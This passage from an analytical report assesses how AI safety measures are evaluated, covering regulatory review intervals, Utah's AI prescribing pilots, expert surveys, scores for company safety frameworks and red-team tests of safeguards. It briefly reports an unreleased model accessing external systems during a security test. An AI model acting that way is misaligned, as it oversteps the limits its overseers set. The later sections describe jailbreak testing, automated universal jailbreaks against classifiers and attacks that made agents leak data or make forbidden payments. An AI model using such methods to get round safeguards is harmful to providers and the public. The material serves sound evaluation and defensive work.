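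The company makes an initial evaluation, typically 12 to 24 months after regulators put the measure into effect, and an overall evaluation within four years. It includes the results in the periodic safety reports it sends to regulators and discusses whether the measure needs to change. Regulators request these evaluations for risks of major importance to patients or public health. Ordinary safety monitoring is generally enough for drugs that have only routine measures.

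### Whether such intervals suit AI

One reason for waiting a year or more is that hospitals and doctors need time to change what they do. Another is that it takes many patients to show that a rare reaction has become rarer. These reasons apply much less to a chatbot's responses, because a new filter works as soon as the provider switches it on, and a large service may produce thousands of relevant conversations the same day.

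Suppose a provider wants to know whether an update has cut the share of harmful requests that a filter misses from 10% to 8%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it needs about 3,200 harmful requests for each version. A big service could collect those within days. Human review of all 6,400 requests would take 320 hours at three minutes each, so the speed of evaluation would depend mostly on how many reviewers the provider pays.

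Effects on people, such as emotional dependence, take months to appear. It therefore makes more sense to set a review date for each indicator than a single date for the whole measure. Process indicators would be due for review within days, and outcome indicators after about a year.

Because the model will change during a year-long study, the provider should keep the measure stable and record which version of the model each user had. The study can then evaluate a practice such as referring people to a helpline, though not any single version of the model. The result is less precise than a drug regulator would get, but it is still relevant to whether the practice should continue.

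Measures also need reviews prompted by events or new information, in addition to scheduled ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened its research systems after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a security test. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safety rules were outdated and needed rewriting. With only an annual review, the old rules could have stayed in place for months. In drug regulation, new knowledge about a risk, or approval for a new group of patients, can prompt a change to a measure between scheduled evaluations, and the changed measure may then need its own study.

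### Frameworks, reports and monitoring plans in the EU

For the most capable models, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides the specification between two documents. One of them, the Framework (Measure 1.1), covers the whole company. It sets out the acceptance criteria, the measures each risk tier would require and who is responsible for what. The company must also define trigger points for lighter tests, such as a date, an amount of training computation or a wider group of users. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far, which gives it a reason to prepare the measures before it needs them.

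The company must assess its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. A near miss with a similar model from another company can be such a reason. The assessment covers adequacy (whether the rules suit the risks) and adherence (whether the company followed them) separately, which is sensible because a company can fully follow inadequate rules. Every update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

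The Model Report (Commitment 7) covers a single model, and the company sends it to the AI Office around the time of release. It includes the test results, the measures in place and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It also includes the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which is the closest the Code comes to specifying a result that would force a change. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

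Between updates, the evidence comes from post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5), the planned collection of data on how a model behaves after release. Methods can include user feedback, channels for anonymous reports, rewards for people who find flaws, and access for independent evaluators. Serious incidents have separate reporting rules.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires a monitoring plan for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must actively and systematically collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and use them to check that the system still complies with the Act's underlying requirements, which do not apply before December 2027. Much of the data will have to come from deployers. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool cannot see how often recruiters overrule its rankings unless employers share that information. The article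 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk but sets no performance floor or review interval, so a provider could satisfy its wording by planning to collect a lot of data while committing to very little.

Companies also combine their duties under several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models subject to the EU's rules or California's law on frontier AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, accountability and periodic updates among their shared features. These correspond to the trigger, owner and review dates of a specification. Each company fills in the details itself, so policies that share these features may not be equally easy to check.

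### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device regulators have a more exact tool for products that keep changing, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future updates in the plan before making them, and the regulator approves the plan together with the device. Updates that stay within the plan need no new application. The US Food and Drug Administration expects the plan to include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For instance, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a skin cancer detector on images from a new camera, and to release the update only if the detector still catches at least 92% of cancers in a fixed test.

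British regulation does not yet formally include such plans, although the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, supports them. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* (June 2026) reports how regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers tried the idea on three real products. The participants found problems that would arise for AI measures generally, though their views are not official policy.

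One product uses a large language model to summarise patient records. Participants thought a plan could probably cover small changes to the model's instructions, but replacing the model with another version would usually need a new assessment. Because the model can produce different summaries of the same record, the manufacturer has to measure how often summaries contain invented information or omit something important, and set limits on those rates.

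Clinicians check each summary, but participants doubted that this safeguard would remain effective. As people come to trust a tool, they may read its output less carefully. Review time and the number of corrections could serve as process indicators, although both would also fall if the summaries improved. Inserting a few summaries with known errors and counting how many the clinicians catch could help separate the two explanations.

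Small losses can add up over a series of updates if a company compares each new model only with its predecessor. The manufacturer therefore has to compare each version with the one the regulator approved, as well as with the previous one. The test data can also become outdated. Eye2Gene, a research tool that helps to identify inherited eye diseases, may cover more genes over time, which would make a fixed set of test cases less representative of its work. New test cases make it harder to compare new results with old ones, but running the old and new sets side by side for a while would help.

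Participants also wanted plans to define when a manufacturer must return to an earlier version and how it will inform users. Removing the AI entirely may be unrealistic, because a hospital may have changed its staffing and procedures by then. They also thought a plan should exclude any change whose effects nobody can adequately monitor. That seems a good rule for AI measures outside medicine too.

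### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah writes specifications of this kind into agreements with companies. Under a law in force since 2024, the state can relax certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI system. The law requires each agreement to set out the limits on use (which may include the number and types of users), the safeguards, what the company must disclose to consumers, and what it must report to the state.

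In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

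These triggers are easy to verify, since anyone with a count of patients knows which stage should apply. But the count shows how much the system has been used, not how well it performs. Even if the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without a serious error, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild, but not for a drug that can kill. Weekly sampling is also a slow way to find problems. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% contained an error, they would find an error in only about one week in five.

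An earlier pilot shows why the performance floor has to come first. Since January 2026, Doctronic has had a 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) to renew existing prescriptions using AI. The pilot covers 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommendation to renew in about 6.5% of all cases.

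Whether 91% agreement is good depends on what the disagreements were about. A disagreement over the length of a renewal is less worrying than one over a dangerous combination of drugs. The company grades incidents by risk, and the state's website lists those reported so far as between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. However, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

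The pilot also caused a dispute over who should have seen the specification. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter of concern, noting that the board had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. State officials answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Whether or not the board's concerns were justified, clinicians can contribute most before an agreement is signed, while the limits and thresholds can still be changed.

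### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives an unusually exact figure for one of the company's measures. It describes a central system that tracks research workloads and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt or pause a job. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if it breaks down itself. The halt is part of a wider set of defences that OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

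An auditor could use a drill to test the action, the time limit and the behaviour in a breakdown. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the model. If monitoring software took ten minutes to detect a problem and a member of staff took five more to decide, the model would run for 15 minutes and 35 seconds, and a faster halt would make almost no difference. A complete specification would limit the whole period from the model's first harmful action to the stop. The 35 seconds apply to OpenAI's own research, so they don't show how quickly the company could withdraw a model from customers.

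### A worked example

Routing is a common measure for conversations about self-harm. Software detects signs of danger and passes the conversation to a more careful model or a person. Utah required the company behind ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenagers, to set up a similar protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

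The specification below is for an imaginary chatbot for adults, and all the figures are invented. The chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, and 10,000 of them, each with a different person, show signs of self-harm.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Risk | A user who is thinking of self-harm receives a method, encouragement, or no route to help |
| Target population | Adults whose messages show such thoughts, in every language the service supports |
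| Trigger | A detector, which runs after each message, gives the conversation a score above a fixed level |
| Action | A safer model writes the next reply and all later ones, and the screen shows a helpline for the user's country |
| Performance floor | The detector catches 90% of conversations with signs of self-harm and flags at most 0.2% of the others |
| Owner | The head of user safety, who can restore an earlier version without the product team's consent |
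| Process indicators | Share of 1,000 scripted test conversations that the system routes correctly; share of routed conversations that show a working helpline number |
| Outcome indicator | Share of routed users who report harming themselves in the following month, against a random half who see the helpline but keep the ordinary model during the first year |
| Review dates | Process: every week and before each release. Outcome: after 12 months. Everything: after any death linked to the service |
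| Expected side effects | Nurses and novelists get more cautious answers; some users hide their feelings or move to a less careful chatbot |
| Result that forces a change | Fewer than 880 correct tests: restore the previous version within 24 hours. No fall in self-harm after 12 months: redesign the response |

At the performance floor, the detector would correctly flag 9,000 conversations a week and wrongly flag about 20,000, so fewer than one flag in three would be correct. This would be hard to defend if the measure blocked people, but here a wrongly flagged user gets a slightly more cautious answer and a phone number they don't need.

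The alarm goes off below 880 correct results out of 1,000, rather than below 900, because results vary by chance. A detector that truly catches 90% would score below 900 in almost half of all weeks, and staff would soon stop taking an alarm set at that level seriously. The same detector would score below 880 about once a year. If its true rate fell to 87%, the alarm would go off in about four weeks out of five.

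Scripted tests cover only the phrasings their writers thought of, so reviewers also need to look for real conversations that the detector missed. There would be about 1,000 of these a week among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. Reviewers will find far more by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the trigger level, though they will still miss people who express distress in ways the detector does not recognise at all.

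Calls to the helpline are easy to count, but a call is a user's response to the measure rather than an outcome, and it may or may not prevent an injury. The provider should record calls and report them separately from self-harm.

The outcome indicator takes much longer to measure. Suppose 2% of users with the ordinary model report self-harm in the following month, and the provider hopes that the safer model will reduce this to 1.5%. To detect this difference, it needs answers from about 10,800 people in each group. If 5% of the 9,000 correctly flagged users reply each week, the provider gets 450 answers a week and needs 48 weeks to collect enough for both groups. The first outcome evaluation of this AI measure would then come at about the same time as the first evaluation of a drug measure, even though the process indicators arrive every week. The result would also need careful interpretation,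 because the 95% who do not reply may be worse off than those who do, and anyone who has died cannot be counted.

Side effects can make the measure look more effective than it is. If users learn that mentioning suicide switches them to a different model, some will stop mentioning it. The detector will then flag fewer conversations, which looks the same as fewer people being in distress. The scripted tests would not reveal the change, because their wording stays the same. The provider could ask in the monthly survey whether people have held something back, and treat a rise in the share who say yes as a reason to review the measure early.

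## Expert surveys and reviews of company safety documents

Finding out whether a measure reduces harm can take a year and usually requires data that only the provider has. Researchers without such data have asked experts which measures they expect to work and read what companies promise to do.

### A survey of 76 experts

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts about 27 measures for the largest general-purpose models. The researchers took the measures from the literature and shortened the list after 15 people at a California conference rated an earlier version. The final list ranged from filtering training data to safety drills and whistleblower protection.

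The survey ran in August 2024. The 303 people invited were chosen for their publications, their positions or recommendations from colleagues, and were contacted by email and social media. Seventy-six people completed the survey, and another 29 started but did not finish.

The experts rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (and other serious threats to public health). They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

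Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures that scored well on both questions. For each measure, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed across the risk areas, and what else has to happen for the measure to reduce harm.

| Measure | Experts who agreed | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Someone acts on the reports |
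| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | The company changes or delays the release |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | The auditor finds the danger, and someone acts on it |
| External assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% | The company improves its tests and acts on the results |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | An employee notices a problem, reports it and gets a response |
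| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | They overrule a commercial decision |
| Risk limits, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Tests detect that a model has crossed a limit, and the company stops |
| Input and output filters | 51–84% | The filter recognises the dangerous request or reply |

Only the filters act directly on what a user sends or receives. Most of the other measures produce information or give somebody the power to intervene. These choices differ greatly from the safety engineer's preference for safe design, but several experts explained that they distrusted companies' assessments of their own products because the companies want to release them. Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits among their ten measures.

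Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. That figure seems to count everyone who did not answer "not feasible", so it may include people with no opinion. Experts most often doubted the feasibility of identity checks on users (9%), followed by unlearning (8%).

### Perceived and measured effectiveness

The survey covers only perceived effectiveness, which is how well people expect a measure to work. It doesn't cover measured effectiveness, which is the difference the measure makes to harm compared with what would have happened without it. It also had no question about how large a reduction the experts expected, so one who expected 5% and one who expected 80% could both choose "agree". A measure that almost everyone thinks would help slightly can therefore rank above one that half the experts think would help enormously.

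The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. These assumptions make sense for comparing ideas, but they exclude many of the ways measures fail. For example, the experts had to ignore the kind of problem testers found when they received no alerts from ChatGPT's parental controls.

The survey's results also depend on who answered. About 6 of the 76 respondents worked in industry. Based on the percentages that Uuk and colleagues give, roughly 12% of the industry experts on their list completed the survey, compared with 27% of the academics and 29% of the people at non-profits. The researchers suggest that academics and non-profit staff may worry more about AI risks. Industry staff who run filters may also know more about how filters fail. Three of the paper's six authors work for the Future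 of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies. Every expert rated measures in all four areas, so a specialist in discrimination also rated defences against nuclear risks.

The result could have been very different if everyone had answered. If 91% of the 76 respondents supported a measure but only half of the 227 who did not answer would have, support among all 303 would be 60%. Even in a random sample of 76, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the order of the top eight measures means little. The experts were also thinking of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and may have changed their minds since.

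We cannot measure the rate of a harm that has never happened, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a chatbot's help, so we have to rely more on expert judgement. That judgement would be more useful if experts forecast results that researchers could check, such as how much a new filter will reduce successful attacks in an upcoming test. A few dozen such forecasts would make it clearer whose judgement to trust on questions that no test can settle.

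### 831 measures in 13 documents

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), catalogues what specialists recommend. It collects 831 measures from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and proposed laws. The researchers tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed them, so people extracted them instead. The researchers sorted the measures into four categories and 23 narrower kinds.

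| Category | Measures | Most common kind | Least common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) | Staged release (8) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) | Protection against conflicts of interest (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) | Outside access to systems; users' rights (19 each) |
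| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Safety engineering for models (38) | Model alignment (9) |

The remaining 16 fitted nowhere. One of them was "avoiding hype".

Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of mentions doesn't show how important a measure is or how many companies use it. Whistleblower protection was among the survey's top eight, yet accounts for only 10 of the 831 entries. The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice, since a document that splits testing into twenty steps adds twenty entries instead of one. Two documents, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the entries, or 45%.

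The number of documents that mention a kind of measure is probably a better guide. All 13 mention risk management and 12 mention testing and auditing, but only five mention staged release and three mention conflicts of interest. But agreement can be superficial, because the documents use "risk management" for different activities. Four of the 13 also don't link their measures to particular risks, so an evaluator would have to guess which harm a measure should reduce before testing it.

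### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Companies set out their own intentions in safety frameworks such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a French non-profit. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

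Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the scorers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their standards. But a company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

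The criteria include thresholds for how well a safeguard must work once a model becomes dangerous enough to need it. OpenAI scored 75% for describing such thresholds in words, because it distinguishes between resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and allowing only trusted users access. Meta, which referred only to reducing risk to "moderate" levels, scored 10%. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, or above 25% for evidence that its safeguards meet its thresholds.

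The frameworks are also weak on checking whether measures keep working. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on this, at 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic's framework required it to state in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted risk. Google DeepMind wrote that it may update its measures "if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release, but did not commit to regular stress tests. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for letting outsiders repeat their safeguard tests.

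In the winter 2025 edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies treat risk and found similar gaps (announced in Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Three had no public framework. Anthropic described its stricter safeguards as broad outcomes without measurable protocols, OpenAI and Meta gave examples of possible safeguards, and xAI listed measures without tying them to its risk thresholds.

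Seven experts graded nine companies for the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The reviewers still found few numerical thresholds. They also found that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

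Document reviews are strongest in comparisons like this, because anyone can check the old text against the new. Stelling and colleagues describe a similar case at xAI. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. xAI had released Grok 4 a month earlier, and the model's results in cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

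### How much the criteria decide

The ranking depends on what the scorers count and how they weight it. If SaferAI had left out governance, OpenAI would have overtaken Anthropic, by about 33% to 29%, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 would have dropped from third place to fifth. If it had doubled the weight of risk treatment, Google DeepMind would have passed Meta. Either choice would be reasonable. The large differences, such as the one between Anthropic and Cohere, would remain in both cases.

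The scorers also have a stake in the ratings. Three of the six SaferAI authors helped to write the paper from which they took their criteria, and SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's framework. However, it publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or reader can dispute any of them. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. Its reviewers used SaferAI's indicators but chose their own weights. They gave a B- to an Anthropic framework that they considered a retreat from the one SaferAI had scored at 34%, so the two groups evidently apply different standards.

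Some criteria have little to do with whether a measure works. For example, one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could disagree with that call and still run effective filters.

Agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the MIT team's 13 documents include the expert survey, the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index and the paper behind SaferAI's criteria. If several of these studies recommend independent audits, for example, they may partly be repeating one another.

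### Whether companies do more than they write down

Some companies with low scores appear to do more than their frameworks describe. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's framework only gives examples of safeguards, but that the company released GPT-5 with refusal training, real-time monitoring and action against individual accounts. xAI scored 5% for the treatment of risks, yet Grok 4 had filters for biological and chemical weapons. SaferAI deliberately left such details out because a report on one model does not commit the company to do the same for the next.

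Companies also have a legal reason to promise less than they actually do. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation of their own frameworks, so precise promises are legally riskier than vague ones.

Safety documents can also overstate what companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. Outsiders can't tell from the documents which companies do more than they promise and which do less. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine answered in 2026, and it has to assume that their answers are true. Safeguards that a company hasn't promised also fail to serve part of a framework's purpose, because the company can drop them without anyone outside noticing.

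Auditors with access to internal records could settle some of these disputes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much the audits add to the evidence on measures will depend on what the auditors examine. The Anthropic framework that SaferAI scored already provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

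## Tests of safeguards against deliberate misuse

A company can follow all its procedures and still have a filter that fails. In red-teaming, people or programs try to obtain output that a safeguard should block, and an evaluator counts how often they succeed. Unlike surveys and document reviews, this tests the product itself, but the result depends on choices the evaluator makes beforehand.

### Designing the test

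"Help with weapons" is too broad a harm to score, so evaluators write a set of target questions to stand in for it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous in themselves, so that a tester who got past the safeguards would do no harm.

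The result also depends on who the testers are, because a chemist with a month to work may get past a safeguard that stops a teenager trying for one evening. Anthropic recruited its testers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. For a later test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it gave testers access through the programming interface, which lets one person send thousands of attempts automatically. Evaluators also have to decide what happens after a blocked request. If a provider normally suspends accounts that keep breaking the rules but lets testers carry on, the test measures only the filter and understates the protection of the whole service.

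Many answers are only partly useful to an attacker, so evaluators need a rule for what counts as a success. In both of Anthropic's tests, a language model compared each answer with a list of details that a full answer would contain. In the later test, an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. This threshold is reasonable but arbitrary. An answer with 45% of the details counts as a failure, even if the attacker could find the rest in a library.

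The target in both tests was a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on the whole set of questions. This is much harder to find than a way to get one answer. A technique that worked on each question half the time, independently, would get answers to all eight questions in the later test only 0.4% of the time. A strict rule makes sense for weapons, because someone trying to build one needs help with many steps. But a system can still give a fair number of harmful answers when no universal jailbreak has been found.

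Evaluators also need a rule for which requests count as attempts. Anthropic counted a tester's requests only if the classifiers had refused more than 5% of them, because other testers might have been using their access for ordinary work. Without this rule, harmless requests would have made the success rate look lower than it was. The rule could exclude a very skilled tester who rarely triggers the classifiers, although that person would presumably still report a success to collect the bounty.

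### Attack success and over-refusal

A filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero. Evaluators therefore need to report the over-refusal rate (the share of legitimate requests blocked) alongside the attack success rate, for the same version of the safeguard at the same setting. A provider can usually lower one rate, while raising the other, by changing the score at which the filter blocks a request.

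The over-refusal rate depends on which harmless requests the evaluator counts. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests. If one request in 200 is about legitimate biology, and the wrongly blocked requests are all in that group, the filter blocks 10% of legitimate biology requests. Some biologists will move to another product. A useful report gives the rate for ordinary traffic and, separately, for people whose legitimate work most resembles the misuse the filter is meant to stop.

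### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models that read requests and replies and block dangerous ones. The "constitution" is a written description of what the classifiers should block and allow. Anthropic uses this description to generate training examples of both kinds, so it can cover a new danger by editing the description and retraining the classifiers.

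The table gives the main results. The first row is a prototype, and the second is a version that Anthropic retrained to refuse less.

| System | Design of the test | Attack result | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active testers, over 3,000 hours in about two months, ten questions | No universal jailbreak | Too high for practical use |
| Retrained version, early 2025 | 10,000 attacks written by a language model | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points |
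| Second generation, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours, about 198,000 attempts, eight questions | No universal jailbreak; one flaw that Anthropic classed as high-risk | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |

The best-known claim about the first generation is that it withstood thousands of hours of attack, but this was a version that refused too many harmless requests to be released. The version with an acceptable rate of such refusals was first tested mostly on machine-written attacks. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in five days. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

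These two results are roughly consistent. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. Four people succeeding in 3,700 hours is a rate of about one per 925 hours. The comparison is rough because the systems and the definitions of success differed, but the first result did not prove that the classifiers were unbreakable.

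The second generation improved both figures. In 10 million ordinary requests, an over-refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals, whereas the 0.38-point rise meant 38,000 more. Part of the gain came from judging each reply together with the conversation before it. Another part came from a first check that needs little computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one (the section on choosing measures gives the arithmetic). The design used a fortieth of the computation needed by a single classifier that reads every exchange in full.

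All these figures are out of date for users of Anthropic's current models. Claude Fable 5.2 also has to block cyberattacks, and attackers and defenders may ask the same questions. The over-refusal rate for weapons questions is therefore probably a poor predictor of how often the model will wrongly refuse a security engineer.

### Tests by a government institute and by the public

Anthropic designed and scored the tests of its own classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, attacks the safeguards of several companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reported that its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later.

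That is a forty-fold improvement, which a yes-or-no result would have hidden because both models failed. The added time matters because many people would give up within seven hours and the provider has longer to notice them. Yet seven hours is one working day for an expert, and a determined group could work for many such days. The Institute also found that protection varied a lot between companies and types of harm, so the forty-fold figure should not be generalised from these two models to the industry.

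Expert time can also become obsolete as a measure if attacks are automated. Davies and colleagues at the Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The attack triggered a great many flags while it searched, so a provider that watches for repeated flags from the same account may be able to stop it, even though the filter alone would eventually fail.

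*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public competition of 2025, which tested a different kind of safeguard. In 44 realistic settings, participants attacked 22 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. They tried to make the agents break the rules of the organisation using them, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded.

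About 3.3% of the attacks in the competition succeeded, but attackers can try repeatedly. Zou and colleagues collected strong attacks from the competition into a standard test and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not much more resistant. Attacks that worked on one model also often worked on others, which weakens the case for using a second model as an independent layer of protection.

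### What 300 failed attempts prove

If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, that is about 4.9%. A higher rate would make this result less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is almost exactly 1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

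A safeguard that fails in 1% of attempts gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 63% for 100 attempts at 1% each. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Chance per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
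| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4.4% | 36% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses the 4.4% success rate from Anthropic's 10,000 machine-written attacks. With that many attacks, chance could shift the rate by only about 0.4 percentage points either way. The row isn't a forecast for one person, because the rate is an average over many different attacks, some of which may work every time and others never.

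The attempts in a test may not be independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each tried ten times with trivial changes, they provide little more information than 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of distinct approaches tried as well as the total number of attempts.

It also fails among attackers, because they learn from blocked requests and their next attempt is usually better. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure multiplies that chance by 1.05. The attacker then has a 93% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 10% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 0.1%. Once one person has a technique that works, others can copy it, and their first attempt may succeed almost every time until the provider finds the technique and blocks it.

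The success rate per attempt is best suited to comparing two versions of a safeguard under the same attacks. The effort needed to find the first universal jailbreak and the time the provider needs to repair the flaw are together better indicators of how long a safeguard will hold. If an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak and the provider needs two weeks to notice it, that expert can bypass the safeguard most of the time.

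### Removing dangerous material from training data

Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes its models for download and so cannot rely on filters to prevent misuse. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company wanted to reduce the model's hacking ability while keeping its general programming skill.

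In Moonshot's internal test, the model had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, while a version without the measures scored 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The comparison with an unfiltered version is a good design because it isolates the effect of filtering. That effect was modest: without filtering, the score would have risen 57.5 points over the previous model's, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Someone who downloads the new model still gets a far more capable hacking tool than before. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing a model that would extend hacking ability beyond what already exists. A score in the company's own test is not enough to establish whether it met that aim, or how much of the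 lost ability a user could restore with further training.

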